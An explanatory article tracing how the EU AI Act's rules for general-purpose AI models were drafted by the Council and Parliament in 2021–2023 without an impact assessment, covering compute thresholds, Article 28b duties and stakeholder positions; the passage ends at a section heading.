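# How the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI were adopted without their own impact assessment

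## What the rules require and what an EU impact assessment is for

The EU AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for uses it treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and places obligations on companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products.

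The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 with an impact assessment, a study of the problem, the policy options and their costs and benefits. The proposal dealt with uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The member states' governments and the European Parliament added such rules in 2022 and 2023, and no EU institution made a comparable assessment of them.

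### How an EU law is made

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The text then goes to the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from national governments. Each of these co-legislators can amend the text, and the law passes only if both adopt the same wording. To agree on that wording, negotiators from all three institutions usually meet behind closed doors in a "trilogue", and Parliament and the Council then each vote on the result. This process is called the ordinary legislative procedure.

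The AI Act went through the EU legislative process in a little over three years. According to Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, the Council settled its position in late 2022, Parliament did so in June 2023, and the trilogue ended that December. (Uuk helped shape the rules on general-purpose models and works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that pressed for them.) Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

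The Commission carries out an impact assessment while preparing a proposal, so the assessment covers what the Commission is considering at that point. If the co-legislators add a new chapter two years later, that chapter will not be covered unless someone extends the assessment.

### What an impact assessment contains

The Commission carries out an impact assessment whenever it expects an initiative to have significant economic, social or environmental effects. According to the European Commission's *Impact assessments*, the report must describe those effects, particularly those on small firms and competitiveness, and identify who will be affected. It must also state whom the Commission consulted and the results of the consultation.

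The order of the analysis matters as much as the topics, and the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for an Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Regulation* (2015), which contains the text that the three institutions settled on that December, describes it. Analysts first establish whether a problem exists, how large it is, what its consequences are, and whether the EU needs to act. They then map out alternative solutions and, where possible, the short-term and long-term costs and benefits of each, in numbers as well as words. They also examine the cost of taking no action at EU level, called the "cost of non-Europe".

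An impact assessment of a rule on general-purpose models would estimate how many companies a given threshold would cover and how much each would have to spend. It would also compare that threshold with other criteria, such as the number of users, and with a purely voluntary code. Commission studies ordinarily include this kind of analysis.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board then checks the quality of each draft and issues a written opinion on it. The Board is part of the Commission, though the Commission describes it as independent. The Commission sends the assessment to Parliament and the Council, and publishes it with the opinion and the proposal so that outsiders can see where the Board found the evidence weak.

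The institutions' text calls impact assessments a tool for reaching well-informed decisions and "not a substitute for political decisions". It adds that they must not unduly delay law-making or interfere with the legislators' capacity to propose amendments. A legislature can therefore pass a law despite a damning assessment. The assessment still provides a public record of the options and the numbers, which critics can test before the law is passed and evaluators can use afterwards.

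### What Parliament and Council agreed to do about their own amendments

The European Commission's *Proposal for an Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Regulation* (May 2015) would have obliged Parliament and Council to assess any substantial amendment before adopting it, at any stage of the procedure. After such an amendment, any of the three institutions could also have called for an independent panel to examine, among other things, whether the amended law avoided disproportionate costs and was practical to implement.

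The negotiators dropped the panel and made the duty to assess conditional. Parliament and Council will carry out impact assessments of their substantial amendments "when they consider this to be appropriate and necessary for the legislative process". What counts as substantial is "for the respective Institution to determine".

An outsider could enforce very little of this clause. An institution that prefers not to assess an amendment can decide that the amendment is not substantial, or concede that it is and decide that an assessment would be inappropriate, unnecessary or too slow. The clause sets no test for these judgments and does not require the institution to give reasons. The Commission's public summary says the co-legislators "can also" assess substantial amendments, which is closer to the clause's practical effect than the word "will", which makes it read like an obligation.

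A neighbouring provision makes the Commission's original assessment the normal starting point for any further work by Parliament and Council. This helps when an amendment adjusts something the Commission studied, but much less when the subject is new. Another provision lets the Commission supplement its own assessment during negotiations, on its own initiative or at the invitation of either co-legislator. So there were several ways to get the general-purpose rules studied, and any of the three institutions could have started the process.

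The European Parliament's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2016) records that members approved the agreement by 516 votes to 92, with 95 abstentions. The institutions signed it on 13 April 2016, and it was in force throughout the making of the AI Act. Whether they broke it in 2022 and 2023 was later disputed.

### Duties for every provider

The rules are set out in Chapter V of the Act (Articles 51 to 56) and three annexes. They apply to the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. They apply wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Offering access to a model over the internet, publishing it for download and building it into one's own product all count as placing it on the market.

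Article 53 contains the basic duties. In the account that the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives of them, every provider must:

- keep technical documentation and hand it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, or to national authorities;
- give documentation to "downstream" firms that build the model into their own systems;
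- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used in training.

The file for the authorities covers the model's architecture, how the provider trained and tested it and on what data, and how much computing power and energy this took. Downstream firms get a version that covers the model's purpose, how to integrate it and its limits. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

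Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its architecture and information on its use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or excludes companies above a certain number of users. A model is also not exempt if its provider makes money from access to it. Several well-known "open" models come with terms of this sort, so a model described as open may not be exempt.

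### Measuring a model in FLOP

The Commission relies on a single measurement, training compute, to decide which models are general-purpose and which of those belong in the stricter tier. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, used to train a model. Each step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total does not measure the speed of the computer that did the training.

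For a language model there is a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and four more to calculate how to correct the parameters. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^23 FLOP, and training one with a hundred billion parameters on the same text takes about 10^25.

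The lower of these numbers comes from guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025. In its answers to questions about them, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This too is a rule of thumb. The rules don't cover a model above this threshold that only transcribes speech, and they can cover a smaller model that is versatile. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

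The same guidelines cover the many firms that adapt somebody else's model. Such a firm becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, which few firms do. A firm that passes this threshold with an ordinary model has to document only its own changes.

### The stricter tier

Article 51 creates a second category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. In the Act, systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Commission's examples are models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and models that escape human control.

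A model belongs in the tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once the model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that negotiators set in late 2023. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as test results, the number of users and the tools that the model can operate.

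Article 55 adds four duties for providers in this tier. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack. These duties also apply to open-source models in this tier. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, so the Commission notes that providers of open models may have to do this work before they publish.

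| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities and downstream firms | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if based abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

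Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers usually know beforehand, because they have to reserve computing power for a large training run well in advance. The duty can therefore apply months before there is a finished model to examine.

Counting training compute takes some judgment. The total includes compute used to generate artificial training data, even data the developer later discards, but leaves out failed experiments and test runs. The guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, so a provider whose honest estimate is 8 × 10^24 may be just over the 10^25 threshold.

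Crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can try to rebut, with the burden of proof on the provider throughout. Along with its notification, the provider may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark scores, for instance, or scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from compute). The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties stop applying from the day the provider hears of the decision. If not, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

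The Commission can change the threshold, or add others, by a delegated act, a measure that changes specified details of a law without a new law. Parliament and Council have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The 2016 agreement commits the Commission to assess the impact of its delegated acts when it expects significant effects, and that commitment has no escape clause like the one for the co-legislators. A significant change to the 10^25 threshold would therefore call for an impact assessment, although the institutions adopted the threshold without one.

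### How much of this is paperwork

On the day the Act entered into force, Bommasani, Hau and two colleagues at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*. The paper counts the requirements in the provisions on general-purpose models and labels each as either a disclosure, where the provider hands over information, or a substantive requirement, where the provider has to do something else. It also records who receives each disclosure and which of four classes of provider each requirement covers.

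They found 25 requirements, most of them disclosures to governments or downstream firms. Only one disclosure, the training summary, is both specific to these models and public. The only substantive requirement for a model without systemic risk is the one on copyright. The other substantive requirements apply mainly to the stricter tier.

The count is a fair guide to the kind of law this is and a poor guide to its cost. In most cases the same information goes to both authorities and downstream firms, so 25 requirements amount to fewer than 25 separate jobs. In the other direction, "ensure adequate cybersecurity" counts as a single item, the same as filling in a field on a form, though securing a frontier model against theft could absorb a large budget. Anyone costing the rules would need to know, above all, how many providers fall into the upper tier and how much of the testing and security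 work they would have done anyway. (Bommasani and colleagues were not neutral observers. They had put forward their own compromise text in December 2023, with more disclosure to the public, and they regret that the final Act gives outside researchers no right of access to models.)

### Fines and dates

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a start-up with €50 million in sales, the maximum is €15 million, or 30 per cent of its sales. Parliament's 2023 text had set lower limits, of 2 per cent or €10 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model and restrict access to it, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when these powers took effect.

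The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that come onto the market from that date. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce the duties, and the AI Office promised patience towards companies that signed the code of practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that providers can follow to show compliance. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

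In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, largely because the technical standards were late, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules, which were the core of the proposal that the Commission assessed in 2021, will therefore start to apply more than two years after the general-purpose rules, which it did not assess.

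## The Commission's assessment and the Council's first rules, 2021–2022

The European Commission published its *Impact Assessment* (2021) alongside the proposed AI Act on 21 April 2021. More than 1,250 stakeholders had commented on a 2020 policy paper and more than 130 on an outline of the assessment, and outside consultants had written the Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Commission's quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, approved the assessment in a second opinion, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*.

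### What the Commission costed

The assessment is about what people do with AI. It starts from six problems: risks to safety, risks to fundamental rights, authorities that lack the powers to check compliance, legal uncertainty for businesses, public mistrust, and national rules that diverge. It then compares five options:

- a voluntary label;
- separate rules for each sector;
- binding requirements for high-risk applications only;
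- the same requirements, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other applications;
- binding requirements for all AI, whatever the risk.

The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk applications and voluntary codes for the rest, so its main cost figures are for a single high-risk system. According to the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the supplier of an average system worth about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, which together come to roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The business or public authority using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, where the use required it.

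The cost to the whole economy depends on how many systems count as high-risk. The Commission estimated that no more than 5 to 15 per cent of all AI applications would. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) says the Commission gave this figure to counter the criticism that it was overregulating a young market. The argument is sound if each product has a known use, so that most products fall outside the rules. It is much weaker for a model that thousands of other products rely on, because a few of those products will almost certainly be high-risk and the model's developer may not know which.

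None of the six problems or five options singles out general-purpose models. The assessment does call AI as a whole an "emerging general-purpose technology", but this is the economists' term for an invention that spreads through the entire economy, as steam power did. The option of regulating all AI would presumably have covered general-purpose systems, but without treating them differently from other AI, such as spam filters. The technical chapter describes a field in which most systems still followed rules written by programmers. In a survey of 9,640 companies that the Commission cites, 10 per cent used AI to process language and 7 per cent used it for "creative and experimentation activities".

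Lee and Chaudhry, in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, call the proposal itself "conspicuously devoid of references to general-purpose AI". In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, the Commission did say that suppliers of "pre-trained models" should cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that used their models. Recitals do not create duties of their own. Kutterer explains that the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, trained for a task such as classifying images, and expected companies building high-risk products to get whatever information they needed from their suppliers.

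### An exemption comes first

Uuk writes that respondents to the public consultation of August 2021, including his employer, the Future of Life Institute, warned that the proposal did not address models that spanned its high-risk categories. He wrote this five years later and had an interest in showing that the gap was visible early, but the Council took up the same problem within three months of the consultation, which supports his account.

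Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months, and the one in the chair, called the presidency, drafts compromise texts for the others to discuss. In their turns, Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic each proposed different rules on who should be responsible for a general-purpose system.

| Council text | Who would have had duties | What duties | Impact assessment planned |
|---|---|---|---|
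| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Firms that put a general-purpose system to a regulated use | All the duties that came with that use | No |
| French draft, May 2022 | Developers of systems that might serve high-risk uses, except smaller firms and those that ruled out such uses | Most of the high-risk requirements, applied directly | No |
| Czech draft, September 2022, and general approach, December 2022 | Broadly the same developers as in the French draft | Certain high-risk requirements, adapted by the Commission at a later date | Yes |

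Slovenia reasoned that a general-purpose system could end up inside another company's product, and that the system's developer might have little or no influence over whether that product complied with the law. This reasoning appears in a progress report of 22 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). (Nearly all the Council's papers on the Act have this title, so the dates are the best way to tell them apart.)

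A week later, on 29 November, the Council of the EU's draft *Proposal for a Regulation* (2021) settled the matter in the developer's favour. Under its new Article 52a, placing a general-purpose system on the market would not in itself bring the system under the Act. Anyone who then gave the system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would count as the provider and take on the provider's duties. The article also covered open-source systems.

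The accompanying recital, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), described general-purpose systems as those able to perform functions such as speech recognition, video generation, question answering and translation. It treated them as having no "intended purpose". The Act classified systems by their intended purpose, so a system without one could not be high-risk.

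Under the Slovenian draft, a small company that built a tool for screening job applicants on another firm's language model would alone have had to meet the high-risk requirements, including those on training data that it had not chosen and might never see. The model's developer would have had no obligations to it under this article. The same progress report records complaints from several governments that the Act would burden small businesses with costs that large ones could absorb. Exempting developers would have made that problem worse wherever the developer was the larger firm.

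The Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* describes this draft as excluding all general-purpose systems, while Uuk calls it the earliest hint of a gap in the Act's structure. Both descriptions are accurate, because Slovenia addressed these systems separately in the Act in order to exempt them.

### France puts duties on developers

The French presidency reversed the exemption in its draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), which deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c. According to the covering note, the change was meant to divide responsibilities more fairly between developers of general-purpose systems and the companies that use them in high-risk products.

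The new duties covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. They applied even if the developer supplied only a pre-trained model and left the customer to adapt it. The developer would have had to:

- manage the system's risks and meet standards for the quality of its data;
- write technical documentation and keep it available to authorities for ten years;
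- supply information and instructions for use;
- ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- check the system's conformity with these requirements, and monitor it once it was on the market;
- give companies building high-risk products the information they needed to comply, subject to protection for trade secrets.

France left out the requirements on automatic logging and human oversight, which make more sense for a finished product. The developer would also have carried out the conformity check itself, with no outside auditor.

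A further clause required developers of general-purpose systems to read "possible use" wherever the high-risk rules mentioned a system's intended purpose. The maker of a language model would therefore have had to consider the risks of recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and every other high-risk use the model could plausibly serve, whereas the maker of a recruitment tool has to consider those of recruitment.

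The rules exempted small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law means firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. The rules also exempted any developer that explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and did not have "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A developer that noticed statistically significant trends of misuse had to act to prevent more of it.

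It is hard to say how many developers would have remained subject to the rules. Almost any large developer could have avoided them if a line in the instructions was normally enough, but almost none could have if a model's wide availability was itself a reason to expect misuse. The cost of the French draft would have differed enormously between the two readings, and neither the draft nor its covering note contains a cost estimate or calls for one.

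The Commission's 2021 figures were a starting point, because France had borrowed requirements whose costs the Commission had already estimated, and a think tank reused the figures in 2023. But they were for a €170,000 product with one purpose, so they don't show how the cost of managing risks grows when one model has hundreds of possible uses, or how much a customer saves when the developer has already done part of the work.

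Part of the cost might also have arisen without new rules. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how far EU rules would spread abroad, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) noted that developers of foundation models might want products built on their models to meet certain EU requirements by default. If customers would have demanded documentation and testing anyway, the law added only the costs beyond that. An impact assessment would have had to separate the costs the law added from those that would have arisen anyway, and the Council had no such analysis when France presented its full compromise text on 17 June 2022.

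### The Czech compromise and the promised assessment

The Czech Republic took over the chair in July. It began with a debate among governments on four unresolved issues: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, enforcement and national security. General-purpose AI was not one of them. But governments then sent written comments on the French articles, and the next Czech version was very different.

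That version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2022) of 23 September, no longer applied the high-risk requirements directly. Instead, the Commission would have to specify how they applied to general-purpose systems in an implementing act, a measure that sets out how a law is to apply in practice. The act would have to be "based on a detailed impact assessment" and take account of technical feasibility and the state of the market. The Czech draft also closed a loophole that would have let large companies claim the exemption for small and medium-sized enterprises through smaller partner firms.

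The Council kept this arrangement in its final position, known as its general approach. The covering note to ministers, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2022) of 25 November, states that the implementing act setting out the detailed rules would be "based on a consultation and detailed impact assessment". The Council repeated these words to the public in a press release on 6 December, the day ministers adopted the position. The Commission republished the release as the Council of the EU's *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022).

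A covering note and a press release are not part of a law, so neither could have bound the Commission. But in the 2016 agreement, the Commission committed to assessing delegated acts and implementing measures with significant effects. The Council therefore moved the details from the law to a procedure in which an assessment was no longer optional.

Unusually, the co-legislators would first have decided that certain high-risk requirements applied to general-purpose systems, and the Commission would then have consulted, studied the costs and worked out what each requirement meant for a developer that did not know how customers would use its system. According to *EU common position on AI set of rules*, published by the business website BizToolCase, the Commission would have had a year and a half from the Act's entry into force. On the Act's eventual timetable, that period would have ended in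 February 2026, six months after the final rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

An assessment at that stage could have used evidence that nobody had in 2022, such as the number of developers on the market and how they already tested their models. It could have changed how demanding each requirement was. But it would have come too late to consider whether the high-risk requirements were appropriate at all, or whether a voluntary code would have been enough, because those questions would already have been settled in law.

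The design also shifted power towards national governments. A committee of national officials votes on most important implementing acts and can block them, while Parliament has no veto. The covering note presents this as an advantage, since member states would "keep the final say". Kutterer writes that leaving the details for later also avoided a clash between governments' increasingly divergent views. The promise of an assessment was therefore a way to postpone a disagreement as well as a commitment to evidence.

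Industry groups objected to the rules. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, said that the Commission's own draft had not included general-purpose AI and that the effect on open-source software was unknown, and it called a full impact assessment "crucial". Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, opposed including general-purpose AI in the Act at all. It argued in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) that doing so undermined the Act's risk-based approach, and that guaranteeing cooperation between developers and the firms that build on their systems would be enough. Both groups represented companies that stood to bear the costs, but the Council promised in its own note the assessment that BusinessEurope was asking for.

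The governments' ambassadors in Brussels unanimously agreed on the text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers then adopted the text without reopening it. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. However, the Council's drafts show that governments had by then been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year. They had considered it only as a component of high-risk products. The general approach did not address dangers that a very capable model might pose regardless of the product it was in, which is the concern behind the final Act's stricter tier.

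### How the promise disappeared

The Council's position still included the planned assessment when negotiations with Parliament began in June 2023. Parliament's text instead wrote duties for foundation models directly into the law, in Article 28b. The negotiators left this conflict open for months. Before the fourth trilogue that autumn, a Council note listed general-purpose AI among the unresolved topics and described possible "landing zones" for a deal, but proposed no wording.

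A later note from the Council of the EU set the Council's Article 4b beside Parliament's Article 28b and attached a compromise with new rules for models. The December 2023 deal followed Parliament in putting the duties into the law itself. The promise therefore disappeared in the last weeks of the negotiation, when the two sides gave up the Council's version of Article 4b.

The Council had attached an impact assessment to the implementing act that would bring the duties into effect. Once the law itself contained the duties, the Commission no longer needed that act, and the assessment was dropped along with it. The negotiators could have asked the Commission to update its 2021 assessment before the final votes, as the 2016 agreement allowed, but they did not. The duties that replaced the Council's plan included evaluation and security requirements for the most advanced models, which neither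 the 2021 assessment nor the Council's drafts had covered.

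## Parliament's foundation-model rules and the final negotiation, 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Parliament, unlike the Council, still had more than six months of work left on its position. In that time its members wrote duties that applied to AI models themselves, regardless of their use. The law firm Linklaters reported that ChatGPT's rise had "significantly disrupted the debate in the Parliament".

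### The spring draft

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the work as co-rapporteurs. By April 2023 Parliament had a draft, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, built around the "foundation model", a term coined by researchers at Stanford University. The term meant a system trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The Council had treated such systems as possible parts of high-risk products, but the April draft gave developers duties even if no high-risk product ever used their models.

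The draft would also have required developers to vet and monitor their customers. Before a firm could build on a model, the developer would have had to collect the firm's contact details, a copy of an identity document, any trade-register number and a written commitment to use the model lawfully. The developer would then have had to check how a random sample of customers used the model, and report serious incidents to national authorities. For a company selling access to thousands of firms, this could have been one of the more expensive duties in the text. Parliament left the customer checks out of the article it adopted in June.

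The same draft defined a "large training run" as one that needed computing resources "above a very high threshold". The AI Office would have issued guidelines on where that threshold lay and kept a record of known runs, but none of the developer's duties depended on the threshold. Members of Parliament were therefore already considering training compute eight months before negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP, though only as something for an authority to monitor.

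The report that Parliament's two lead committees adopted contained 771 amendments. It exempted open-source AI components but not open-source foundation models, as Open Future noted. The full Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, with 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament and Council record.

### Article 28b, duty by duty

The rules for foundation models are in Article 28b of the text that the European Parliament adopted. A developer had to comply before putting a model on the market, whether it sold the model alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence. It had to:

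- work out what harm the model could reasonably be expected to do to people's health, safety or basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, then reduce those risks and document any that remained;
- train only on data subject to "appropriate data governance measures", including checks on the suitability of the sources and on bias;
- design the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them throughout development;
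- use technical standards to reduce energy use and waste, and make the model's consumption measurable;
- write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for downstream firms, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in a public EU database.

Developers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against output that broke EU law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

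Some of these duties were ordinary paperwork whose cost a consultant could have estimated in 2023, but others were much harder to price. Article 28b required only "appropriate levels" of interpretability, the degree to which people can understand why a model produces a given output, and corrigibility, how readily they can correct it. Both were open research problems for large language models, and complying might have meant writing a few pages of explanation or running a standing research programme. The duty on risks was just as open-ended, since a company would have had to decide which harms to democracy it could reasonably foresee from a chatbot.

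Parliament conceded in a recital that "expertise in conformity assessment is lacking" for foundation models and that third-party auditing methods were still under development. It therefore relied mainly on developers' own testing and suggested involving outside experts as one method. The energy-saving duty would not have applied until the relevant standards were published.

Article 28b had no exemption for small firms, although the French and Czech drafts in the Council had both included one. It also had no tiers, so a start-up with one modest model and a university group giving its model away had the same list of duties as OpenAI. Only the word "appropriate" allowed the burden to be adjusted.

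### What members had to go on

At the end of March 2023, Parliament's research service published a short note for members, *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023). Madiega explained how the models worked and listed concerns about discrimination, toxic language, disinformation, privacy, copyright, liability and the labour market. He also mentioned the call by some AI experts for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

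Madiega then summarised what academics and think tanks had proposed:

- Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested a separate risk category for general-purpose systems, with monitoring modelled on the EU's law for large online platforms.
- Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted the Act to concentrate on specific high-risk applications, with duties on transparency, risk management and non-discrimination.
- Küspert, Moës and Dunlop wanted rules that took account of the value chain, open-source strategies and different business models.
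- Engler and Renda favoured soft commitments, such as a voluntary code of conduct, and clearer responsibilities along the value chain.

Madiega covered the problem and the options but did not compare the options' costs and benefits. The only sum of money in the note is a Gartner estimate that investment in generative AI had passed $1.7 billion. Members could see that a voluntary code was a serious alternative, but they could not tell from the note what they would gain or lose by choosing Article 28b instead.

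A note of this kind is meant to be brief, so it would be unfair to fault its author for not producing a fuller study. Parliament could have ordered one under the 2016 agreement, but it did not ask for an impact assessment of the duties it was adopting. It had no objection to impact assessments as a method, since it wrote in a recital on AI's energy use that the Commission should conduct one before deciding on further intervention.

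### Ten companies against twelve requirements

The day after the vote, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published the first systematic comparison of the draft with companies' practices. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) extracted 22 requirements from Parliament's text and picked the 12 they could check from public information. Three of these were about data, two about computing resources, four about the model itself and three about its deployment.

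The researchers wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, for a maximum total of 48, and applied these scales to ten developers and their flagship models. The two lead authors scored every developer independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The whole team then resolved the differences through discussion.

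No developer came close to full marks. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic scored below 25 per cent, and only Hugging Face/BigScience, the developers of the open model BLOOM, reached 75 per cent. Developers of open models tended to do well on data and computing resources, where EleutherAI earned 19 of 20 points. Developers of closed models did better on deployment, where Google's PaLM 2 earned 11 of 12. Many developers scored 0 or 1 on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. The draft required developers to explain any risk they could not mitigate, but none of the ten did.

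Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether compliance was feasible. They took the higher of OpenAI's and Hugging Face/BigScience's scores on each requirement, which added up to 42 out of 48. They concluded that many developers could reach the high 30s or 40s through plausible changes, and that much of the work would be small compared with building and providing the model.

The combined score of 42 shows that, for almost every requirement, at least one of the two developers had already done most of what the draft asked. It doesn't show that one company could do all of it, because some of the requirements conflict. As the researchers observed, publishing a model's weights makes it easy to be open about what the model contains but difficult to control how it is used later.

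The scores are an even weaker guide to cost. A company might score 0 on copyright because nobody there had written the summary, which would be cheap to fix, or because the summary would invite lawsuits, which would make compliance more expensive. The test also covered only what companies had published, so a developer with thorough internal testing could score badly. But the researchers left out several of the most substantive requirements because outsiders could not check them, and they warned that their scores therefore understated the difficulty of complying with all 22.

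Even so, the exercise would have been a useful first step in a cost study. Estimating a rule's incremental cost, the part that firms would not have spent anyway, requires knowing what they already do. Stanford had produced a rough account of this from public documents within a day of the vote. The remaining step was to estimate the cost of closing the gaps, which would have required asking the companies.

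### The companies' letter

At the end of June, more than 160 executives, investors and academics signed the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, the Council and Parliament. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, organised it with the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg and the chairman of Airbus, René Obermann. O told Reuters that their main target was Parliament's text, because it had moved "from a risk-based approach to a technology-based approach".

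The signatories warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks", and predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw. They gave no figures for these costs and did not ask for an impact assessment. But they called safety testing before release, labelling of AI-generated content and a duty of care in development "requirements that must be enforced". They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body that could revise them quickly.

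Few of the signatories led companies known for building large models. The three founders of Mistral AI, a Paris start-up, signed, as did Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Many more ran companies such as Carrefour, Danone, Renault and Siemens, which were more likely to buy access to a model than to train one of the largest. If developers' costs rose, developers could charge these companies more or decide not to offer some models in Europe.

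But the same companies also stood to gain. The Mozilla Foundation argued that if developers dealt with flaws in the model, small firms building on it would not have to repair faults they could not reach. This argument depends on developers being able to do the work most cheaply, which is plausible for anything they can fix once for all their customers but less convincing for risks that depend on how a customer uses the model.

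Other groups thought Article 28b was too weak. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) urged negotiators to keep it in full and to add compulsory third-party assessment before release, notice to authorities at the start of large training runs, and a staged roll-out of new models. To indicate what a regulator would cost, the institute cited Britain's civil aviation authority, which had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and its nuclear regulator, which had about £90 million and 700 staff. It argued that an EU body for AI should have well above those levels, and suggested that a fee on the largest developers could pay for it.

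### Two tiers

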